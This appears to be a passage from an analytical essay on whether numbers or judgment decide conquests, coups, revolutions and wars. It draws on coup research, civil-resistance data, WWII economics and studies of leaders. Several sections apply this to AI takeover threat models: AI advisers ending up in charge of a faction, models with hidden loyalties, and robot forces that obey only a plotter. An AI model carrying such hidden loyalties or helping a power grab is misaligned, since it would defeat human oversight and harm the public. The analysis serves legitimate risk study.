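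Pizarro's own record supports this. He had the same character and roughly the same abilities on all three voyages, but by the third he knew where the Inca Empire was and had a license from the Spanish Crown, and a civil war had broken out while he was preparing. He was also able to try again because the Incas did not respond to his earlier visits by preparing to destroy him. Better judgment, learned from the first two voyages, may have helped him on the third, but it would have been of little use against a united empire with the emperor's army waiting on the beach.

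### Borrowed labor

The marginal test is whether more workers or a better decision would have changed the result, and in Mexico the answer differs by group. A hundred extra Spaniards at the siege would have added less than 0.1% to an army of more than 100,000. But if Tlaxcala's rulers had listened to Xicotencatl in either 1519 or 1520, the expedition would almost certainly have ended there. A few decisions therefore brought in most of the labor, as the judgment view predicts, but the people who made them were mainly those who already controlled that labor.

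In comparing these conquests with AI, Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge, rather than a war between humans and robots. In that scenario, the AI would need something that a faction badly wanted, such as the ability to break into enemy networks. The faction could supply the soldiers and local knowledge, so the AI would not need a million copies of itself to do the fighting or a better understanding of politics than everyone else.

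However, Tlaxcala could get guns and horses only from the Spaniards. A government or political movement that wants help from AI today can choose among several developers, and so can its enemies. If both sides have similar AI systems, neither gains from them the kind of advantage that made 250 exhausted Spaniards worth saving.

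## What decides whether a coup or revolution succeeds?

Cortés found allies who had their own armies and wanted to fight. Officers plotting a coup need help from an army that still takes orders from the government, and they usually have only a few hours to get it.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how coup plotters succeed. He compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes two older views that compete with his theory. In one, a coup is a battle that the stronger or more skillful side wins, and in the other, it is an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

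Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they did not want to get their soldiers killed for a lost cause. Plotters therefore have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact." *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, explains it as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has changed sides, which comes true if enough officers believe it.

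This is why plotters so often start by capturing a radio station. According to Orbach, Singh thinks the content of the broadcast matters as much as the station. In Singh's view, plotters should announce that they are in control and that the important commanders support them, rather than explain why their cause is just.

### The coordination game

Singh models a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing," in the words that Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes from him. Suppose that two officers each command a unit in the capital. Officer A prefers the government and Officer B prefers the plotters, but both care most about not ending up on opposite sides. With invented payoffs, their choices look like this:

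| | B supports the government | B joins the coup |
|---|---|---|
| A supports the government | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| A joins the coup | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

If both support the government, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both join the coup. Let q be the chance, in one officer's opinion, that the other will join. Officer A expects 2q from joining and 3(1 − q) from staying loyal, so he joins if

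2q > 3(1 − q), which means q > 0.6

By the same calculation, Officer B joins when q > 0.4. If each officer thinks the other has a 30% chance of joining, both stay loyal, even though B would like the coup to succeed. At 70%, both join, even though A dislikes the plotters. A convincing broadcast could raise their estimates from 30% to 70% without changing their opinion of the government.

Public announcements work better than private ones because each officer also needs to know what the others have heard. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, described a tactic from Singh's book in an interview with Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call a meeting of the army's top commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. Some have agreed and others have been vague, but if nobody objects, each commander leaves thinking the rest support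 the coup.

Filan doubted that someone with a third of the army could beat someone with two thirds. Davidson agreed that the smaller group could not win if the larger group knew that all its members were loyal. But if those members are unsure of one another, even a tenth of the army could storm the main buildings, frighten key commanders into silence and declare victory. Loyal officers cannot safely ask around to find out how many others are loyal. Extra soldiers thus help the plotters mainly by making their claims more believable, so a company at the radio station may help more than a division in the provinces.

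### Why senior officers succeed more often

Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders have higher rank. He sorts them into three levels. Coups from the top are usually led by generals, those from the middle by the majors, lieutenant colonels or colonels who run the fighting units, and those from the bottom by captains, junior officers or enlisted men.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a large gap in their own data for 1950 to 2017. They divided coups into two groups according to whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, for example as defense ministers, heads of the armed forces or members of a junta. Their totals and percentages imply these numbers:

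| Leaders | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Sutton objects that rank may just measure hard power, since a general has more soldiers under him than a colonel. But a general usually has to move those soldiers by giving orders to colonels. If direct control of troops decided coups, colonels should do at least as well as generals. A general can also summon the commanders to a meeting, issue orders that look routine and credibly claim that the army is behind him. These advantages come from his position rather than his judgment, because he would lose most of them on the day he retired, when his judgment would be as good as before.

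An officer's position can change while his rank stays the same. In Egypt, Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a coup against the king in 1952 and another against his own ally, General Naguib, in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count the 1952 coup as the work of outsiders, although Naguib took part. They count the 1954 coup as the work of insiders because Nasser, still a colonel, by then belonged to the junta. Both coups succeeded, so they don't explain the gap in success rates, but they show that the gap is about access to power and not only rank.

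Part of the gap may come from how willing each group is to gamble. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters choose when to act, so the success rate mostly reflects the odds they are willing to accept. In a simple version of this argument, a plotter who gains G from success and loses L from failure acts when the chance of success exceeds

L / (L + G)

If plotters would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one half, which is close to the overall success rate in both datasets. Generals and captains would succeed about equally often if they all waited for even odds, but junior officers seem to act on much worse odds, perhaps because they have more to gain, expect to lose their freedom anyway or misjudge their chances.

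Capozza's model also gives no weight to the number of plotters alone. It weights them by their arms, command and closeness to the center of power, so adding people to a mob does not turn it into a coup.

All these success rates leave out plots that never became open attempts. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition of a coup attempt, which requires open action by part of the security forces and excludes mere conspiracies. A plotter who was arrested after approaching the wrong general does not count as a failure. The data therefore miss many of the mistakes most relevant to the judgment view, and they make plotting look safer than it is.

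### Moscow, August 1991

The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after two days, although the plotters had about as strong a position as plotters can have. The head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had persuaded the Soviet vice president, prime minister, defense minister and several generals to join him, according to The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*. On the morning of August 19, the plotters sent tanks into Moscow and silenced the city's only independent political radio station, as ADST's *End of an Era* (2014) describes.

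The plotters had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then a Soviet republic. His aide Gennady Burbulis recalls in *The Inside Story of the Failed Coup* (Burbulis and Berdy) that he found Yeltsin furious that morning at his country house outside Moscow. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, and publicly condemned the coup. That evening the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, appeared on television to explain why he had taken over, and viewers could see his hands shaking.

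According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin but lost the contest over expectations. Yeltsin's side spread the story, much of it false, that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to believe their troops would disobey and called off an attack on the White House at the last moment.

Other accounts put less weight on expectations. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* reports that the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building. This fits Singh's theory if the men refused because they thought the coup was losing, but if they would have refused to fire on civilians in any case, their own preferences explain the refusal. The Moscow Times (2018) gives a third explanation, that ministers, generals and KGB officers saw a chance to take over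 valuable state assets and did not want to save the old system. In the game, that would mean the payoffs had changed, and not just the officers' beliefs about one another.

All three explanations count against the volume view. The plotters already had more tanks than they were willing to use, so a tenth more would have made no difference. They would have done much better to use the ones they had to arrest Yeltsin before he reached the White House. That might not have been enough, since the mayor of Leningrad also opposed the coup, but it would have removed the person the Moscow opposition gathered around.

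### Can every failure be a failure of messaging?

The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 is harder for Singh's account to explain. The plotters captured the state broadcaster and used it to address the country. But President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that one broadcast no longer decides the outcome when a country has many television channels and social media, and that Singh was wrong to dismiss street protests. *Turkey: How the Coup Failed* (2017) attributes the government's survival partly to the ruling party's control of the media and its resources for mobilizing supporters.

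Singh told an interviewer that night that the plotters had failed to make success look likely. *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), which reports the interview, adds that no coup leader appeared on television. This fits Singh's advice about the content of the message. But if a poor message is blamed whenever a coup fails after capturing a station, no failed broadcast could count against the theory.

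Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar complaint in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Singh says a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters spread confusion about who was in control. But loyal mid-ranking officers ended the attempt by arresting the plotters, which suggests to Rabinowitz that loyalty mattered more than messaging. She also thinks a regime's popularity may matter before any message is sent, because officers more readily believe that a hated government has fallen.

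Orbach gives two examples of ideology limiting what plotters could make others believe. In July 1944, officers trying to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. The claim lost credibility when people heard that Hitler was alive, because everyone assumed that soldiers would obey him. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some generals seemed ready to back them. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the revolt, and nobody important could support it any longer.

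The coordination game can accommodate both cases. If Officer A values loyalty to the emperor at 9 and a successful coup at only 1, he joins only if he thinks Officer B is more than 90% likely to join. He also knows that B has heard the emperor's order. But then the theory no longer supports Singh's conclusion that ideology does not matter in coups, only that it matters less in armies without a strong shared loyalty. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach suspects that they reflect conditions there.

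Public opinion is a poor guide to whether a coup will succeed, because privately held opinions do little to help a government if nobody acts on them. A reviewer at Good Authority argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule, and later admitted she was wrong.

### When numbers count directly

Mass campaigns let people act on those opinions in public. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%.

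Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of this difference to the size of the campaigns. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 active participants, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In a country of 50 million people, that is 1.75 million. With more data, Chenoweth found two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011.

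These crowds win because the government depends on many of the people in them and on their relatives. They rarely overpower an army. Strikers stop paying taxes and running the railways. A soldier facing a large crowd is more likely to know somebody in it, and officials begin to wonder whether they will need friends in the next government. Large crowds therefore work partly through the expectations Singh's theory describes, because people treat the crowd as evidence of who will win.

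It is hard to tell how much turnout causes success, because people are more willing to join a campaign that already seems to be winning. A government close to collapse will therefore face larger protests. The sample also includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, which leaves out most of the movements that never grew.

Leaders' choices also affect how many people take part. A nonviolent campaign can attract parents, pensioners and cautious civil servants who would never join a guerrilla army. A one-day strike may draw people who are afraid to be seen at a protest march. But these methods increase participation only if many people are already angry enough to take part.

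Mass campaigns have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8%. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns also fell, from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. The drop in participation fits the idea that numbers matter, but Chenoweth also blames movements for relying on street demonstrations and neglecting strikes, and thinks governments have learned to divide their opponents. Social media may have made it easier to gather a crowd without first building an organization that can plan and negotiate, which would leave campaigns worse at directing the people they recruit.

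### Petrograd, October 1917

The Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, with the methods of a coup and the support of a mass movement. Most of the people they relied on were already organized before they decided to act. In August 1917, workers armed themselves as Red Guards when General Kornilov's troops advanced on the city. The Bolsheviks then won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet, the elected council of workers and soldiers. Their party had perhaps a few hundred thousand members in a country of more than 100 million.

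In October, the Provisional Government planned to send much of Petrograd's garrison to the front. The Soviet responded by setting up a Military Revolutionary Committee, which put its own commissars in the regiments and told soldiers to ignore any order it had not approved. Most soldiers wanted to stay in the city, so they readily accepted this. That gave the Bolsheviks something like a general's authority over the garrison.

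Vladimir Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, was in hiding when he wrote to the party's Central Committee in mid-September to demand an immediate uprising. The committee did not act on his letters. On October 10 by the old Russian calendar, he came to a meeting in disguise, and the members present voted 10 to 2 for an armed uprising but set no date. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev voted against it because they expected it to fail and thought the party could gain more from the coming elections.

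The fighting started two weeks later, when the government closed two Bolshevik newspapers. The Military Revolutionary Committee called this an attack on the revolution and began taking over bridges, railway stations and the telephone exchange. At ten in the morning on October 25, it announced that the government had fallen. This was a clear case of making a fact, because the ministers remained in the Winter Palace until early the next day.

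Leon Trotsky, who chaired the Soviet and helped direct the rising, estimated that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took part. Most of the garrison stayed in its barracks. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, left to find loyal troops and returned with only several hundred Cossacks. Singh's theory explains the rising better than Chenoweth and Stephan's does, since the active force was small and uncommitted soldiers decided the result by doing nothing. But those soldiers were uncommitted rather than loyal because months of war, shortages and political organizing had turned them against the government.

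Trotsky claimed in his diary in 1935 that the October Revolution would have happened without him if Lenin had been in Petrograd. If neither had been there, he thought, the party's other leaders would have prevented it. Lenin's September letters and the votes of Zinoviev and Kamenev against the insurrection support him. But he was hardly neutral, because he had lost the struggle to succeed Lenin and was reminding readers how close they had been.

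The historian Alexander Rabinowitch gives more credit to the wider movement in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976). He attributes the party's success largely to its open structure and its close ties with factories and barracks. Local Bolsheviks knew that many workers and soldiers would fight to defend the Soviet but not to put one party in power, so they waited for the government to attack first, which it did on October 24. Rabinowitch thinks the immediate rising that Lenin wanted in September would probably have failed.

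This makes Lenin's judgment of timing look worse, but he may still have changed the outcome. A national congress of soviets was due to open on October 25, and most of its delegates favored a government made up of several socialist parties. Lenin insisted on overthrowing the Provisional Government before the congress could decide. Many moderate socialists walked out of the congress in protest, which left the Bolsheviks free to form a government by themselves. Rabinowitch considers this a crucial consequence of the rising.

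Ten percent more Red Guards would have changed little, because hardly anyone was fighting against them. Without Lenin, the Provisional Government would probably still have fallen within weeks, but a coalition might well have replaced it. The movement brought down the old government, and a few decisions determined who ruled afterwards. Who rules afterwards is what matters to anyone trying to seize power, but Lenin could not have taken power without the movement.

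### If machines replace the people who must cooperate

In both coups and revolutions, the outcome depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power. They focus mainly on people who use AI to seize power and identify three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

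In Filan's interview, Davidson says that mature democracies have recently looked less robust to executive coups than to military ones, and that AI makes executive coups more plausible. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader has to keep a coalition together, so he needs public justifications that his supporters can accept. He also has to avoid giving orders that his officials would find outrageous. AI systems that followed instructions more readily than officials do would largely free him from these constraints.

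The same change would also help coup leaders hold on to power after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually stepped down because so many people had stopped cooperating. If AI had been able to do those people's work, the officers might have stayed in power.

Davidson's most extreme example is soldiers. If a US president ordered the army today to help him stay in power illegally, most officers would probably refuse, partly because each would expect the others to. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the president alone. Plotters could win with only 10% of the robots secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing whenever it was unclear who was legally in charge.

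In the coordination game, Officer A changes his mind when his estimate of q changes. A robot with fixed instructions does not need to estimate q, so neither a broadcast nor a crowd can make it switch sides. Fixed instructions could equally help the defenders. If the 90% had orders to protect the courts and the legislature, the 10% would be heavily outnumbered and would probably lose. The outcome would depend on whoever wrote the instructions, possibly years earlier.

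Numbers would then matter much as they do in a battle, while persuasion would matter mostly before the coup and involve far fewer people. Plotters who recruit soldiers one at a time risk exposure with every approach, whereas a developer who puts a hidden loyalty into one model gets it in every copy. This makes the plot much easier to keep secret at first, but a single inspector who found the loyalty could expose all the copies at once.

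Mass campaigns would lose much of their influence if governments no longer needed the participants. Bahrain may offer a partial precedent. In 2011, more than Chenoweth's threshold of 3.5% of the population protested, but the government's security forces included many foreigners, and it brought in troops from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. These men had fewer relatives in the crowd than local soldiers would have. Robot security forces would have no relatives there at all. A general strike would also be much weaker against a government whose power stations and tax offices ran on AI.

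All this assumes AI systems good enough to replace most of the people a government relies on. Until then, the technicians who maintain the robots and the officers who supply them could still refuse to work, and each would decide based on what they expected the others to do. But fewer people could refuse, so plotters would have fewer to convince.

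## Do resources or leadership decide wars between states?

Coup plotters can win by convincing most of the army not to fight. A government at war usually faces an army that does fight, so numbers and equipment should matter more. Wars between states also offer better data than coups or conquests, because governments keep records of their soldiers, weapons and spending.

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle divided theories of victory into three groups. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), these explain victory by larger numbers, better technology or force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons.

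Biddle checked how well size and military spending predicted the winners of wars since 1900. The side with the larger population, economy, army or military budget won roughly half to three fifths of the time, depending on the measure, which is only slightly better than chance.

Datasets of wars make resources look less important than they are, because governments choose which wars to fight. Suppose states have 100 disputes. In 60 of them, one side is much stronger and would win a war 90% of the time. In the other 40, the stronger side would win 55% of the time. If every dispute led to war, the stronger side would win 76 of the 100. But if the weaker side gives in without fighting in 55 of the lopsided disputes, only 45 wars take place, and the stronger side wins about 59% of them. A dataset of wars would leave out the 55 disputes that the stronger side won without fighting, even though superior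 resources mattered most in those.

Selection also affects which weak states enter the data. A small state that chooses to fight a much larger one probably has some advantage that the figures don't measure, such as a better army or a promise of help.

### Skill spread through an army

Biddle thinks force employment, or how armies use their troops and weapons, explains much of what numbers cannot. Since the First World War, artillery and machine guns have been able to destroy almost any large group of soldiers in the open. Armies survive by using what he calls the modern system, which, according to an online summary of *Military Power*, includes cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressive fire and independent movement by small units. For example, one group fires to keep the defenders' heads down while another runs to the next ditch, and then they swap roles.

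Extra soldiers help only if they live long enough to fight, so superior numbers can be decisive or nearly useless depending on how both sides use their forces. One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, when three British armored divisions attacked near Caen in Normandy. They had over a thousand tanks, far more than the Germans, and heavy bombers had struck the defenses first. But the tanks advanced with too little infantry against a defense several miles deep. The British lost several hundred tanks and did not break through.

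Force employment partly fits both the volume view and the judgment view. A general can order an army to use the modern system, but he cannot choose the right ditch for every platoon. Thousands of lieutenants and sergeants have to make those choices, and they need years of training to make them well. The choices require judgment, but they can mostly be divided among many workers, because one platoon's choice of ditch rarely affects a platoon ten miles away.

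Kugler's review of *Military Power* (2005) describes Biddle's theory as giving force employment, or how armies use their forces, as big a role as the size of armies and the quality of their technology. The evidence comes from a formal model, a few battles and larger datasets. Princeton University Press describes the book's subject as medium- and high-intensity land war, so the book may be less informative about navies, guerrillas or hackers.

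### The Second World War

The Second World War is the strongest case for the volume view. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the economies and armies of the great powers. The output figures below are in 1990 dollars and group countries by their 1942 alliances, so the Allied totals include the United States and the Soviet Union even for years before they joined the war.

| | Allies | Axis | Allied advantage |
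|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1938 | $1,629 billion | $686 billion | 2.4 to 1 |
| Output, 1941 | $1,798 billion | $911 billion | 2.0 to 1 |
| Output, 1944 | $2,325 billion | $748 billion | 3.1 to 1 |
| Soldiers, 1944 | 28.6 million | 14.8 million | 1.9 to 1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns built, 1942–44 | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft built, 1942–44 | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 to 1 |
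| Major warships built, 1942–44 | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 to 1 |

These ratios are approximate. For example, US output grew by 56% between 1940 and 1945 in Harrison's figures, but by 72% in CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*.

Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan won because they fought better, and they came close to complete success against richer opponents. After Germany and Japan failed to win quickly, the Allies had time to mobilize, replace their losses and recover from their mistakes. Harrison thinks German and Japanese forces would have remained able to win throughout the war if the two sides had been equal in quantity.

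Richard Overy objects in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that greater output did not make victory inevitable. Harrison quotes his remark that "no rational man in early 1942" would have guessed how the war would end. In Overy's account, the Allies also had to learn to fight effectively. For instance, after its disasters of 1941 and 1942, the Soviet Union reorganized its tank and air forces, partly by learning from the Germans.

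Harrison's own figures for the eastern front support Overy. In 1942 the Soviet Union devoted about 61% of a $274 billion economy to the war, and Germany about 63% of a $417 billion economy. Germany therefore spent over 50% more, but Soviet factories built about four times as many tanks and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. Part of this gap arose because Germany was also building submarines and fighting in the west, while the Soviet Union received Allied aid.

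Harrison attributes much of the Allied lead in weapons to mass production. Allied factories made a few standard designs with specialized machines and unskilled workers, while German industry relied on skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product. Germany began to move away from this craft system in 1942 and 1943. By 1944 it was building three times as many tanks as in 1942, although its economy had grown by only 5%. Reorganizing production thus raised tank output more than economic growth did.

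China is another case where size alone was not enough. In 1938 it had over three times the population of the Japanese empire and 1.4 times the output, yet it could not expel the Japanese. Harrison explains that China's economy collapsed under attack because it was poor, and poor countries struggled to keep food and supplies moving once war disrupted trade.

#### Where the Allied advantage came from

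The marginal test gives different results for single battles and for the whole war. At Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers learned where the Japanese fleet would attack, and dive bombers fatally damaged three of its aircraft carriers within minutes. Better intelligence and some luck decided that battle. But the United States built 6,755 major warships from 1942 to 1944 and Japan built 438, so a Japanese victory at Midway would probably have delayed Japan's defeat without preventing it.

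Axis leaders had brought most of those resources into the war against themselves. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. That December, Japan attacked the United States, and Hitler declared war on it a few days later. The Soviet Union and the United States accounted for 81% of the Allied great powers' output in 1942. Without them, Britain would have had an output of $353 billion against the Axis's $903 billion.

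The United States was already supplying Britain and might have entered the war anyway, but the Axis had the larger economy until its leaders chose bigger enemies. A tenth more Axis tanks could hardly have made up for those choices. Germany might have kept its position in Europe for much longer if it had avoided war with either of these enemies. The volume view explains why the Allies won once these alliances existed, but not why they formed.

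### The fall of France

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is a much better case for the judgment view. In Harrison's figures for 1939, Britain and France together produced $486 billion and Germany, including Austria, produced $411 billion. Germany had about 2,400 tanks on the battlefield, while France and its allies had roughly 4,000. Germany had the stronger air force, but these totals give no reason to expect that France would surrender in six weeks.

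The German army first planned to make its main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it. General Erich von Manstein proposed sending most of the tanks farther south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. They would then drive to the English Channel behind the Allied armies that had advanced into Belgium. Hitler met Manstein in February 1940 and adopted the idea. The army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, turned it into a detailed plan.

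Changing the direction of Germany's attack mattered far more than enlarging it would have. Germany attacked on May 10 and sent seven of its ten tank divisions through the Ardennes. They crossed the Meuse on May 13 and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied troops. Under the first plan, the same tanks would have met those troops head-on, and another 240 tanks would probably not have changed that.

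The plan worked so well only because the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, made mistakes that helped it. He sent his main mobile reserve, the Seventh Army, to the Netherlands, so he had little left to stop a breakthrough. French officers also expected the Germans to wait for their heavy artillery before crossing the Meuse. Instead, the Germans used aircraft to bombard the defenders, many of whom were older reservists with little training.

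Germany was lucky too. Hitler had wanted to attack in November 1939 with the earlier plan, but bad weather repeatedly delayed the attack. In January a German officer carrying part of that plan crash-landed in Belgium, which gave the army another reason to change it. During the attack, tens of thousands of vehicles crowded the few roads through the Ardennes. Allied bombers might have done enormous damage there if their commanders had recognized the danger in time.

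Manstein's idea also depended on soldiers and commanders who could carry it out. At Sedan, small groups of engineers and infantry crossed the Meuse under fire and captured bunkers largely on their own initiative. General Heinz Guderian then pushed west faster than his superiors wanted. This was the skill Biddle describes, and without it the same plan might have ended in disaster.

The plan also required predicting only a few weeks ahead, so its success is weak evidence about whether long-range strategy has a ceiling. Hitler's longer-range predictions were much worse. He expected Britain to make peace after France fell and the Soviet Union to collapse within months of an invasion. Germany had beaten one great power without gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States could still combine against it.

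#### Short and long wars

The historian Cathal Nolan argues in War on the Rocks that gifted generals can win a battle or a campaign, but usually do not win the long wars that major states and coalitions fight.

Fletcher, Apkarian and colleagues (2011) got a similar result in *War Games* by turning a sociologist's theory of battle into equations and simulating them. Armies with better morale won quickly, and armies with more material won longer wars, often by wearing their opponents down. The simulation shows what the theory implies but isn't independent evidence that the theory is true.

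A good plan can still win a long war if its early victories bring in enough resources. By 1942 the Axis powers had conquered so much territory that the Allies led in output by only 1.3 to 1, based on each territory's 1938 output. But the conquered economies shrank. French output fell from $199 billion in 1939 to $93 billion in 1944. Germany still extracted 30 to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but it got much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe that it had invaded partly for their food.

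### What happens when a leader dies by chance

A leader's effect is hard to isolate in historical cases because countries often change leaders when something has already gone wrong. If growth improves after voters remove a president during a recession, the economy might have recovered under the old president too. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying leaders who died in office from heart attacks, cancer or plane crashes, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy.

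Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 deaths of national leaders between 1945 and 2000. They compared each country's average economic growth in the five years before and after the death. Growth varies a lot even when the leader stays the same, so they tested whether the changes after these deaths were larger than usual.

Let σ be the usual yearly variation in growth, T the number of years on each side of the death, and θ the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, the variance of the change in growth, compared with its usual value, is

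J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

Jones and Olken found that J was 1.31. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5, this gives

θ = 6 × √(0.31/5) ≈ 1.5

A leader one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The result was statistically significant on one test (p = 0.017) and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold on another (p = 0.057).

The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats, and the researchers found no reliable effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties. This suggests that leaders matter most when nobody can stop them. The effect partly reflects the power of their position, as does the higher success rate of generals in coups.

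An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year would make an economy about 16% larger after ten years. That is a large effect for one person, but small compared with the Allies' three-to-one lead in 1944. A leader can change the balance of resources much faster by gaining an ally or making an enemy.

Jones and Olken also looked for unusual changes in wars and civil conflicts after leaders died and found none. But wars are rare, and 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect. The method also shows only that leaders differ in general. *Leader Value Added* points out that it reveals little about how much any particular leader contributed.

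#### Assassins who missed

In a 2009 paper, *Hit or Miss?*, the same two economists used assassination attempts. Assassins may choose countries already in crisis, so comparing those countries with peaceful ones would be misleading. But once someone has fired a gun or set a bomb, chance largely determines whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there.

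"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" covers 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, 59 of which were fatal. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. The results for war were weaker. Assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way and may have helped end larger ones.

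Some of the gap may come from the failed attacks, since an autocrat who survives may use the attack to justify arresting his opponents. Neither study measures what a leader contributes to seizing dominance. A ruler who improves growth might be a poor judge of allies, and a country can become a democracy without gaining any power over its rivals.

Both designs also compare leaders only with their actual or potential successors. If all the candidates for an office were equally good strategists, replacing one with another would change nothing, even if the country's survival depended on good strategy. The studies therefore cannot show what would happen if a far better strategist than any of the candidates took charge.

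### Commanders

Nobody has an equally good experiment for generals. Armies may give their best generals the hardest tasks, which makes those generals look worse, or the best troops, which makes them look better. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, estimated how material and nonmaterial factors affected battles between 1600 and 1973, and their results went against the recent emphasis on technology. Studies like this need ratings of factors such as leadership, and a historian who knows who won may rate the winning general higher.

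Researchers have better evidence about junior commanders. *Frontline Leadership* uses records of 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War, in which each captain led a company of about 100. It estimates each captain's quality from weeks without combat, then looks at desertion during major battles. According to the University of Warwick's *What makes an effective leader?*, desertion was nearly 42% lower under high-quality captains. The researchers also used near-random changes of captain to check that the captain caused the difference.

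If ten soldiers in a company would have deserted under a weak captain, about six would have under a good one. That is like adding four soldiers to a company of 100, although the benefit could be greater if one desertion would have led to others. The study measures desertion, not victory, and doesn't cover the choice of a war or an ally. It does suggest that good leadership helps at every level of an army, as Biddle's theory requires.

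Good captains were hard to pick in advance, because their ability was unrelated to their wealth, education or occupation before the war. They were also more likely to die in battle. A developer that trained one AI model to lead a small unit well could put a copy in charge of every unit and replace any copy it lost. But an enemy who learned to fool one copy could try the same trick on all the others.
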